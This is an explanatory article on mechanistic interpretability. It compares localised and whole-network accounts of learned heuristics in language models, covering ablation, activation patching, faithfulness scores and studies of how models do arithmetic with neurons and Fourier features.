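# Localised and whole-network explanations of learned heuristics in language models

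## What is a learned heuristic, and what does it mean to locate one?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It learns its rules for scoring during training, which adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions. Many of these rules are heuristics, simple rules that give the right answer on many inputs but not on all. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, look for these heuristics in the network. Some expect to trace each one to a few parts, while others think that heuristics work only in combination and that researchers should explain the behaviour of the network as a whole.

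### Rules, procedures and stored answers

Adding in columns and carrying the tens is a general algorithm because it gives the right answer for numbers of any length. A model might instead memorise answers, but a table of every sum up to a total of 1,000 has about half a million rows and doesn't help with any sum outside it. A heuristic covers more cases than a stored answer but does less than a general algorithm. For example, the rule "if both numbers are even, favour even answers" works on sums that weren't in the training data, but it leaves hundreds of possible answers. Several such rules together may narrow these to one. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) call this a "bag of heuristics" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, meaning many rules whose separate contributions add up to an answer, with no single procedure organising them.

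People use heuristics when they read. According to the "good-enough" theory in psycholinguistics, readers often work out only as much of a sentence's structure as they need. *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (Asami and Sugawara, 2024) describes a 2003 study by Fernanda Ferreira in which people took "The professor bit the dog" to mean that the dog bit the professor. The rule "go with the likelier event" would explain this mistake, and it works well in almost any conversation. But when Asami and Sugawara tested 304 English speakers, likelihood made little difference. People answered 87.9% of questions correctly after plausible sentences and 85.4% after implausible ones. They did much worse on questions whose correct answer was "no" (76.5%) than on those whose correct answer was "yes" (96.7%). Asami and Sugawara infer that their readers remembered the words but not the structure, and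 tended to answer "yes" when the words matched. Different heuristics can therefore produce the same misreading, and it takes an experiment to tell which one did.

Suppose a text introduces a technician as "they", moves on to a customer called "she", and then returns to the technician with a blank where the pronoun "they" should go. A language model that repeats the most recent pronoun will answer "she", and one that follows the stereotype of the job will answer "he". Both rules often work. For example, the most recent pronoun is correct as long as the text mentions only one person. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, cite earlier work in which adding one sentence about a second person cut models' accuracy by 34%, on texts where people make almost no mistakes.

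Trinley and colleagues then looked inside models from four families and found both heuristics active alongside a third mechanism, which links the pronoun to the right person. None of the three explained the models' answers alone, but a mixture of all three matched 91 to 99.5% of them. The line between a heuristic and an algorithm is not always sharp. The researchers note that even the correct mechanism may not be a general algorithm, because it relies on the noun and the pronoun appearing together in the opening sentence, and a more awkward text could break it.

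### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which serves as a running state, and each layer adds something to it. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

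where h_0 is the token as it enters the network, Attn_k is what the attention heads of layer k add, and MLP_k is what that layer's feed-forward part adds.

An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each earlier position a weight and adds a blend of their contents, in those proportions, to the current one. In the technician's case a head might carry "they" from the first sentence to the blank. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time and consists of MLP neurons (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron). A neuron's incoming weights determine which patterns raise its activation, and its outgoing weights form a fixed vector. The layer multiplies each neuron's vector by that neuron's activation and adds up the results:

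MLP output = a_1·v_1 + a_2·v_2 + … + a_n·v_n

with a for activations and v for vectors. This makes a neuron look rather like an if-then rule (if this pattern occurs, push the state in that direction), which is one reason why researchers go looking for heuristics there.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the running state by the unembedding matrix to get a logit for each token, which is the token's score before a final step converts the scores into probabilities. Because the state is a sum, each logit is approximately a sum of contributions from individual heads and neurons. The sum is approximate because a normalisation step rescales the state. Probabilities do not add up in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a part which adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending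 on the starting probability.

Layers, heads and neurons are components defined by the architecture, and a learned rule need not fit within any one of them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide into these components, since single neurons and single heads respond to several unrelated things and some representations may span layers. A common explanation is superposition, the proposal that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A list of 4,000 numbers has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If networks exploit this, a heuristic could be a well-defined direction and still be spread across thousands of neurons, each contributing a little. Barez and colleagues caution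 that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons with several meanings can arise even where there are enough neurons for every concept to have its own.

### Weak and strong claims of localisation

The weak claim, that some components matter more than others for a task, is not hard to support. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models balance parentheses, measured the accuracy of individual heads and neurons on four versions of the task, with one to four parentheses. Most of the components that reached at least 70% accuracy did so on only one version, and a smaller group did so on several. This is roughly what we would expect if the components held heuristics, some more general than others. These measurements don't show whether the model would fail without those components.

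The strong claim is that each heuristic sits in a few components that are necessary, sufficient and specific to it. Barez and colleagues give formulas for all three. Take a set of components S and the model's score on some behaviour:

necessity = 1 − (score with S switched off / score of the full model)

sufficiency = score with everything except S switched off / score of the full model

specificity = effect of S on this behaviour / sum of its effects on this behaviour and on a set of control behaviours

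In an invented example, a model scores 0.90 on the pronoun task, 0.30 with four particular heads switched off, and 0.72 with everything except those four heads switched off. The necessity of the heads is then 1 − 0.30/0.90, or 0.67, and their sufficiency is 0.72/0.90, or 0.80. Switching them off lowers the pronoun score by 0.60. If it also lowers the score on each of two unrelated tasks by 0.10, their specificity is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.10 + 0.10), or 0.75. There is no agreed threshold for deciding whether the heuristic is in those heads, and Barez and colleagues concede that any cut-off may be somewhat arbitrary.

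*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) statistically tests a version of the strong claim. It examines circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and their connections that supposedly carry out a given task. An ideal circuit should outscore the full model as often as the full model outscores it. If the circuit is removed, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's. Every connection in the circuit should also make a difference.

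They tested six circuits from the literature. Two were hard-coded, meaning that people had deliberately built them into a network, and these passed all three tests, which shows that a real circuit can pass. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained transformers. Of these, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed two tests, a circuit for completing code documentation passed one, and the other two passed none, though all four did far better than random selections of parts. Barez and colleagues similarly say of the wider literature that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

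Even a perfect score on all three measures would not establish what the components do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role and cites a cautionary example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain impairs the bird's singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the singing recovers. The sudden intervention had impaired singing by disturbing other circuits downstream. To show that a head carries the "most recent pronoun" rule, researchers therefore have to say in advance which answers should change when the head is removed and which should stay the same. Hu and colleagues also recommend that researchers treat the choice of unit, whether a neuron, a circuit or a population of neurons, as a hypothesis to test.

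### Two whole-network claims

A whole-network explanation may mean that the mechanism itself is spread over the network. This is a claim about what is inside the model, so experiments on components can count for or against it. In the pronoun study by Trinley and colleagues, the stereotype heuristic and the correct mechanism share a localised route through the attention heads, while the recency heuristic, which repeats a word, uses a distributed one. A single task can apparently involve both localised and distributed rules.

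A mechanism can be "spread" across a model and still be small. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that selects small sets of neurons within attention heads to intervene on. Even very small sets included neurons from several heads, and sets of 64 neurons ranged across the layers. This counts against the idea that a heuristic can be found in one head or layer, but much less against the strong claim above, which requires few components but doesn't require them to be close together.

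The other whole-network claim is that behaviour is the right level of description whatever the mechanism is. No ablation could refute this, since it concerns what makes a good explanation. Someone could accept that the stereotype heuristic is located in five known heads and still hold that "the model goes by the stereotype when the text gets complicated" is more useful to know. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals. If prediction is the test, a rule fitted only to the model's answers might also pass.

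Barez and colleagues object that behavioural tests cover a finite set of inputs. Such tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one, and they do not identify the mechanism. In the pronoun task, for example, repeating the last pronoun and tracking the right person produce identical answers on texts about one person, so a tester who had only those texts could not tell whether the model was using the heuristic or tracking the person. A better tester would include texts about two people. How much examining the model's internals adds therefore depends on whether testers can think of the revealing inputs without it.

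### Switching parts off and swapping their contents

The simplest way to test a component is ablation, which means switching it off and seeing what changes. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which removes everything the component contributes. But zero is an arbitrary value that the component may never produce in normal use. Mean ablation instead sets the output to its average over many inputs, so it removes only what varies across those inputs and keeps whatever is constant.

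Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how the ablation method can change which connections belong to a circuit. Their example is a tiny hard-coded transformer that computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection. Substituting the value from another input changes nothing, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task that the circuit has to perform.

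Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. Then comes a run on the Colosseum prompt, in which the experimenter overwrites the output of one component, say the feed-forward part of one layer, with the saved Louvre value. The rest of the run goes ahead as usual. The effect is

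effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M might be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Repeating this for every component gives a map of where the landmark makes a difference. The map covers only what differs between the two prompts. Both are English sentences about a location, so components that handle English, or that expect a place name, will not show up. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would bring out the language instead.

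The direction of the swap also matters, because testing only one direction can miss part of a circuit. Putting activations from the altered prompt into the original run (noising) tests whether a component is necessary. Putting activations from the original prompt into the altered run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either one is enough for C, noising A alone has no visible effect because B still works, and denoising either one restores the behaviour.

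A bag of heuristics poses a related problem, because each rule adds only a little to the correct answer's logit. If the experimenter records only whether the answer changed, most rules will seem to have no effect, and the one that happens to change the answer will seem wholly responsible for it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures, particularly the difference between two logits. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different measures, and different ways of altering the prompt, could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

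Patching takes one run of the model per component, which becomes slow when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching is a fast approximation. It uses the gradient, the rate at which M changes as an activation changes, and multiplies it by the size of the swap:

effect ≈ (gradient of M with respect to the activation) × (original activation − replacement activation)

One run on each prompt, plus one backward pass to compute the gradients, gives estimates for all components at once. The formula is a linear approximation of the network's response. Suppose the gradient is 0.5 and the swap changes the activation by 2 (invented numbers again). The estimate is 1.0, but if the response flattens out halfway, the true effect will be smaller. The estimates can also leave out effects that depend on two components changing together. Researchers therefore tend to use the formula to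 find candidate components, and then patch those directly.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the running state at an intermediate layer, as though the network ended there, and lists the tokens with the highest logits. It involves no intervention. Repeating this at each layer shows roughly when an answer emerges. In an illustration from Barez and colleagues, the correct token in a twelve-layer model might enter the top twenty at layer 6 and reach first place only at the end. Nikankin and colleagues apply the same method to the outgoing vector of a single neuron to see which answers it promotes. The lens can miss information that middle layers hold in a form the final matrix cannot properly decode, and a token that does appear may play no part in the later computation.

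### The faithfulness score

Once researchers have proposed a circuit, they usually check it by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the performance survives. Nikankin and colleagues, who did this for a circuit that handles arithmetic, define faithfulness as

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

Here c is the circuit, M is the entire model and ∅ is the empty circuit. NL is the normalised logit, which is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. It equals 1 when the correct answer has the highest logit. NL(c) is its value when every component outside the circuit is set to its average, NL(∅) is its value when all components are set to their averages, and NL(M) is its value in the unchanged model. NL(M) is always 1.00 in their study because they kept only prompts that the model answers correctly.

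With made-up values of 0.97 for the circuit, 0.20 for the empty circuit and 1.00 for the model, the score is

F(c) = (0.97 − 0.20) / (1.00 − 0.20) = 0.77 / 0.80 ≈ 0.96

The subtraction removes what the averages achieve without any circuit. If the averages alone had reached 0.90, the same 0.97 would have given a score of only 0.07/0.10, or 0.70.

A score of 0.96 shows that these components, with the rest of the network held at its averages, come close to the full model's preference for the right answer on prompts of this kind. This is good evidence that the components are sufficient, but not that they are necessary, since components outside the circuit may be able to do the same job. The score also doesn't show what each component does, or whether a quite different circuit would score as well. A test that uses only correctly answered prompts cannot explain the model's mistakes, which is a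 serious gap in studying a heuristic because its mistakes are where it differs from an algorithm.

The score also has to be considered together with the circuit's size, because the whole network, taken as its own circuit, scores 1 without explaining anything. Heimersheim and Nanda regard 80% of the performance from 1% of the components as more impressive than 90% from 10%. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that search for circuits, computes faithfulness at many circuit sizes and plots the curve. One of its two measures is the area under the curve, which rewards finding components that help performance. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller when the circuits match the full model more closely.

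Components that work against the right answer complicate both measures. A circuit that leaves them out may outperform the model it is supposed to explain. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a search ranking components by the size of their effect, whether helpful or harmful, will include them and may then score badly on the second measure, even though their effect is real.

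Miller and colleagues show how much a circuit's score can change when only the method of measuring it changes. They retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John buys flowers for someone. Its discoverers had reported that it preserved 87% of the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John". When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole components, the median rose well above 100%. Ablating at every position in the text, rather than only at those the circuit specifies, lowered the scores. Results also varied from sentence to sentence under a single method, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit does not match the model on many individual sentences even though it does on average.

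## Do language models do arithmetic with neurons that can be picked out?

Arithmetic suits the search for heuristics because researchers can list every question, know every answer and say exactly which questions a rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in four open models: Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The number in a name is the model's size in billions of weights. The prompts were calculations such as "226 − 68 =", with no worked examples. Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it must produce "158" in one step. With numbers up to 300, it correctly answers 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of whole-number divisions.

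### Following one subtraction through the network

The search began with activation patching. While the model worked on "226 − 68 =", Nikankin and colleagues swapped in the output of one attention head or MLP layer, at one position in the prompt, from a random other calculation such as "21 + 17 =". Their measure compares the probabilities of the two answers before the swap (P) and after it (P*):

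effect = ½ × [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)]

Suppose the swap lowers the probability of 158 from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003 (invented numbers). The effect is then ½ × (2 + 0.5), or 1.25. Because the formula uses relative changes, the tiny rise for 38 counts four times as much as the large fall for 158. This could distort the ranking, but the same components ranked highest when the researchers used logits instead.

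The first MLP layer works on each token separately and adds information about the number. One of its neurons activates for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers that end in 8, such as 68. A few attention heads then copy this information to the equals sign. Three of these heads serve all four operations. One copies from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number. From about halfway up the network, the MLP layers at the equals sign use the copied information to produce an answer. The researchers confirmed the timing with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the answer from the network's running state. The probe was accurate only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

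The resulting circuit keeps the MLP layers but needs only six attention heads for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication. Its faithfulness (the share of performance it keeps without the rest of the network) averages 0.96, with a low of 0.90 for multiplication. The localisation is still rather coarse, because the MLP layers hold most of the model's weights.

### From layers to neurons, and from neurons to rules

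Each MLP layer in Llama3-8B has about 14,000 neurons. When Nikankin and colleagues patched them one at a time, very few had a large effect. They could keep only the top 200 neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5%, set the others to their average activations, and still get high faithfulness. This comes to 3,200 neurons per operation across 16 layers. They had to analyse each operation separately because roughly 45% of its important neurons were unique to it.

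Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers on a grid. Many of the plots showed clear bands or stripes. Neuron 12,439 in layer 24, for example, is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as "226 − 68 =". Applying the logit lens to its outgoing vector shows that the neuron also promotes the numbers in that range. The researchers call this a direct heuristic, meaning that the neuron detects a pattern in the calculation and raises the logits of the answers that fit.

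An indirect heuristic detects a property of one of the numbers, and its vector seems to carry information for later layers to use. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responds to additions whose first number is small. The answers its vector promotes most are 922, 169 and 322, which make no sense for such additions.

The researchers drew up five families of rules from looking at these plots:

- a number or the result lies in a certain range;
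- it leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5;
- it has certain digits in certain places;
- the two numbers are equal;
- in division only, the result is one of two to four particular values.

A program then matched neurons to rules. For example, if a rule covers 1,000 calculations, the program takes the 1,000 calculations for which a neuron is most active (for a direct heuristic, those where it adds most to the correct answer's logit) and counts how many of them the rule covers. If the count is at least 600, an overlap of 0.6, the program labels the neuron with that rule. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operation, 91% received at least one label.

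The 91% figure calls for some caution. There is no independent record of what each neuron does, so the researchers chose the threshold of 0.6 by estimating false matches by hand. A neuron can also have several labels. One in layer 31 most strongly promotes the numbers from 250 to 259, and its labels include "result between 240 and 270", "result between 250 and 300" and "result with a 5 in the tens place". The rules came from looking at neurons, so their good fit is not surprising. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) instead defines its rules from the task alone.

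### Two knockout tests

A neuron's label describes when it is active, but only an intervention can show whether that activity affects the model's answers. In one test, Nikankin and colleagues set all neurons with a given label, such as "first number is even", to zero. They then measured accuracy on 100 calculations that fit the label and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the calculations that fit the label, and by less on the others. So the labels predict which calculations will lose more accuracy, but even without those neurons the model correctly answered about two thirds of the calculations that fit the label.

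The other test started from a calculation instead of a rule. For each calculation, the researchers identified all the rules that apply to it and removed the best-matching neurons for all those rules at once. Accuracy fell much further than in the earlier test, and far more than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matched neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

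Adding up logits shows how both results can be true. The numbers in this example are invented, and for simplicity only three answers compete:

| Contribution to the logit of | 158 | 157 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the network | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| "Result between 150 and 180" | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| "Result is even" | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| "Result ends in 8" | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Total | 19 | 15 | 15 |

The model answers 158, with a lead of 4. Removing the range rule leaves totals of 16 for 158, 12 for 157 and 15 for the third candidate. Removing either "result is even" or "result ends in 8" leaves 16, 15 and 12. The model still answers 158 in each case, so no single rule is needed, but the lead falls from 4 to 1, which a count of correct answers would not show. Removing both "result is even" and "result ends in 8" leaves 13, 15 and 9, and the model answers 157.

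The effect also depends on which rules are removed together. Removing the range rule and "result is even" leaves 13, 12 and 12, so the correct answer still leads, because these two rules exclude different wrong answers. In a real model, the correct answer leads by a wide margin in some calculations and a narrow one in others, which would explain why removing one type of rule causes a drop of 29 points rather than zero or 95.

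Nikankin and colleagues say the drop is also modest because many neurons do not activate on some of the calculations their rule covers. Later layers may also partly make up for the loss, an effect known as self-repair. But neurons with several labels make the drop look larger, since removing one type of rule also removes parts of others.

In the test by calculation, neurons whose rules apply are active almost by definition, while neurons whose rules don't apply may be nearly inactive, and setting those to zero would then change little. The test therefore shows that the labels can be used to identify the neurons that contribute to a given calculation, but not that they correctly describe what those neurons do.

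### Mistakes, training and limits

If an answer is the sum of small contributions from neurons, a model could get a calculation wrong because too few neurons have rules that match it, or because the matching neurons contribute too little. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 calculations that Llama3-8B gets right with 50 that it gets wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, which is evidence against the first explanation. The total contribution towards the correct answer was slightly lower for the wrong ones, which favours the second explanation, but a slight difference over 100 calculations is weak evidence.

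Nikankin and colleagues used published training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B to test whether the model switched between heuristics and a proper algorithm as it learned. The snapshots ran from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each snapshot, the neurons that would keep their rule to the end accounted on average for 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed. Removing matched neurons was as damaging early on as later, so there was no sign that the model had first used a different mechanism for arithmetic.

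However, even the fully trained Pythia-6.9B gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right with numbers up to 300. It gets 75% of divisions right, but half of the division answers are 0. A model that is better at arithmetic might develop differently during training.

The researchers acknowledge two limits to their study. They chose rules that people can recognise, but the model may divide up the work in some other way. They also studied models that read "226" as one token. Column addition needs separate digits, so a model that reads numbers digit by digit might use a different method.

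### Choosing which mistake the model makes

Breaking Llama3-8B's arithmetic is easier than controlling its answers. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer to an addition. They started with 320 neurons, about 20 per layer. Setting these to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while removing 320 random neurons had no effect.

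They then ran the matching procedure of Nikankin and colleagues on these neurons, using only rules about single digits of the result, such as "ends in 6". Just 66 of the 320, about 20%, got a label. The earlier figure of 91% came from a search with a far longer list of rules to match against, so the two results don't conflict. The share of neurons counted as "explained" therefore depends heavily on which rules the researchers allow.

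Du and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the answer from the activations of all 320 neurons, and used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To turn a final 6 into a 7, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and the top 50 for 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7. When this works, the model answers "120 + 16 =" with 137. The method worked in 81.4% of attempts for the last digit and 68.1% for the tens digit. For the hundreds digit, it worked in only 39.0%, even with 100 neurons. Steering towards the right digit also corrected 213 of the 388 additions in which the model got the last digit wrong.

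This is stronger evidence of a specific role than a knockout would be, because random damage would rarely produce the chosen digit. The intervention was less successful in models of other sizes, though. Its average success rate for the last digit was 49.4% in a smaller Llama model and 42.3% in Llama3-70B.

### A circuit for each digit

The steering results suggest that different neurons may handle different digits. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues tested this in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025). They scored each neuron by how well its activation distinguishes, for example, sums with 7 + 1 in the units column from sums with other pairs of digits there. The neurons with high scores for a column formed that column's circuit. They then replaced the activations in a circuit with those from a different sum. For example, if the columns are independent, a model computing 347 + 231 should answer 573 instead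 of 578 when the activations in its units circuit are replaced with those from 261 + 512 = 773.

In Llama3-8B, the swap gave exactly the predicted mixture in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. When it failed, it mostly didn't disturb the other columns. In Llama3-70B the rates were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%, so either the method finds less of the circuit in the larger model or the columns are less separate there.

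These calculations involved no carrying. Baeumel and colleagues also took the units activations from a sum that does carry, 347 + 415 = 762, and put them into 347 + 231 = 578. A units circuit that handled carrying would produce 582, but the answer that gained most was 572. The carry must come from somewhere else, but they did not find where. Circuits that handle each column independently, without carrying, are more organised than a loose collection of rules, but they are not a general method of addition.

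They suggest that the heuristics may be pieces of these circuits. In a small sample of high-scoring neurons, one that responds to even results belonged to the units circuit, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit. "Result is even" would then be a partial description of a neuron that helps compute the last digit.

However, the digit circuits are large. On average, 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama3-8B belonged to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The two studies selected neurons by different criteria. Baeumel and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity varies with the digits, and many such neurons may have little influence on the answer.

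They also examined Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that reads and writes numbers digit by digit. When it is about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer, it has a large circuit for the hundreds, a smaller and shorter-lived one for the tens, and none for the units. This makes sense because the tens and units are written later. The result also supports Nikankin and colleagues' caution about tokens, because a model that writes one digit at a time has a different task.

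According to Baeumel and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) also found a division of labour in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimates the rough size of the result while a parallel path works out its last digit. For 347 + 231, the first might narrow the answer to between 575 and 584, and the second would supply the final 8, giving 578. Both paths are needed, and together they work much like a range rule combined with a last-digit rule.

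### The same neurons in words and code

All of the neuron searches so far used bare symbols. If the neurons responded only to strings like "226 − 68 =", we would learn little from them about arithmetic in ordinary text. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The format affects performance considerably. Llama-3-8B gets 75.4% of multiplications right as symbols, 96.9% as code and 65.3% as word problems.

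The researchers searched for important neurons in each format separately and kept those that appeared in all three lists. The lists overlapped most when they were short, at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most important neurons are also the most widely shared. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers preserved nearly all performance on addition and subtraction, though multiplication and division needed larger sets. Removing the shared neurons greatly reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. In these tests the attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only for the last part of the computation.

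Next, Naganna and colleagues took calculations that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the formats use one circuit in different states. But the successful run has largely computed its answer by these layers, so copying its activations may simply give the failed run an answer it could not have computed. The experiment shows that these neurons can determine the answer in either format, but it doesn't show why the failed run went wrong.

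The neurons were more stable across formats than their labels were. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B belonged to exactly the same families of rules in all three formats (53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication). This is a strict test, since a neuron may belong to several families. The average overlap between the labels in two formats was much higher, 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, if a neuron is labelled a range detector when a problem is written in symbols and something else when it is written in code, either its role changes or the label was never fully accurate.

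Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, examined whether these parts are specific to arithmetic or serve language in general. They compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. The tasks included calculation in digits, calculation in number words, writing out an expression in words without solving it, and purely linguistic tasks such as choosing "is" or "are". They built each circuit from the 2.5% of connections between components that were most important for the task. They then measured how many connections two circuits share, and how well the circuit for one task performs another.

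The circuits for calculation in digits and in words were similar. Arithmetic and linguistic circuits had little in common, and performed poorly on each other's tasks. A circuit for finding which part of "6 + 2 × 5" to work out first could not find the key word in a short sentence, although both tasks require working out a structure. It also performed poorly on calculation itself. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models may not break a calculation into steps as people do, and mention a bag of heuristics as one possible alternative.

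One exception to their separation between tasks is in Llama-3.1-8B, where the circuit for writing out expressions could also do calculations reasonably well. This effect was weaker with the smallest circuit that passed a faithfulness threshold, so the larger circuit probably included connections it didn't need. The researchers also warn that counting shared connections may understate the overlap, because a few very important connections could serve several tasks.

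### Numbers as angles

In a different account of addition, models place numbers on circles and add by rotation. The coordinates of these positions are called *Fourier features*, after the mathematics of describing patterns as sums of waves. On a circle of period 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so all numbers that end in the same digit share a position. Adding 18 and 4 on this circle means turning 288 degrees (for the 8) and then 144 degrees (for the 4). The total of 432 degrees is one full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of numbers ending in 2. A circle of period 5 gives the remainder when 22 is divided by 5, and a circle of period 2 gives whether 22 is odd or even.

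*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why small transformers trained to add on a clock face use several circles that turn at different speeds. With a single circle, the right answer scores highest, but its neighbours score almost as highly. Wrong answers that are near the right answer on one circle are far from it on another, so only the right answer scores well on all of them.

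Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that full-size language models do something similar. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, almost the same models as Nikankin and colleagues, on sums of numbers up to 99. Their formula for a number's representation combines a straight line with four circles, which gives a kind of helix:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), … ], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

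where C is a matrix fitted to the model's running state. To test the formula, they ran GPT-J on a different sum and replaced the state at the first number with the helix for the original number. This raised the original answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete original state.

In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of addition in GPT-J, attention heads move the helices of the two numbers to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn this into an answer. GPT-J could complete 80% of the sums with only 1% of the neurons. The search for heuristics had a similar result, but Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the neurons with waves instead of rules. Replacing the neurons' actual inputs with fitted waves kept about 75% of the performance.

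This seems to contradict the bag of heuristics, since Kantamneni and Tegmark call their sequence an algorithm and Nikankin and colleagues say there isn't one. Both sides have reason for caution. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step that turns two helices into one, though they suspect that it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b. They also accept that rotation may be only one of several methods, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect. The helix also described the models' states less well in integer division and in multiplication by 1.5. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as a real but partial explanation, since arithmetic involves other features and operations.

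A more recent study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the two accounts largely describe the same neurons. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 using its ordinary mechanism for addition, then converts 14 into February, rather than rotating around a circle of 12 months. When the researchers moved the relevant part of its internal state from a question about months into a plain addition problem, the model tended to output the sum from the months question, such as 14, and never a month.

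They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. Setting these neurons to zero cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer instead left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period.

On a grid of activations, a neuron of period 2 looks just like a rule about odd and even numbers, one of period 5 looks like a rule about remainders, and one with a long period would look something like a range. Feucht and colleagues found two neurons of period 2, one for odd results and one for even. Without these two, the model shifted probability to neighbouring answers of the opposite parity, which the bag of heuristics explanation also predicts.

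The accounts differ on how neurons in the same group relate to each other. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron's rule makes sense by itself. In the groups with longer periods, each neuron adds an arrow of a certain length, and only the direction of the combined arrow gives the sum on that circle. Describing one of these neurons as "remainder 2 when divided by 5" would be roughly right about when it is active, but would leave out how it combines with the others.

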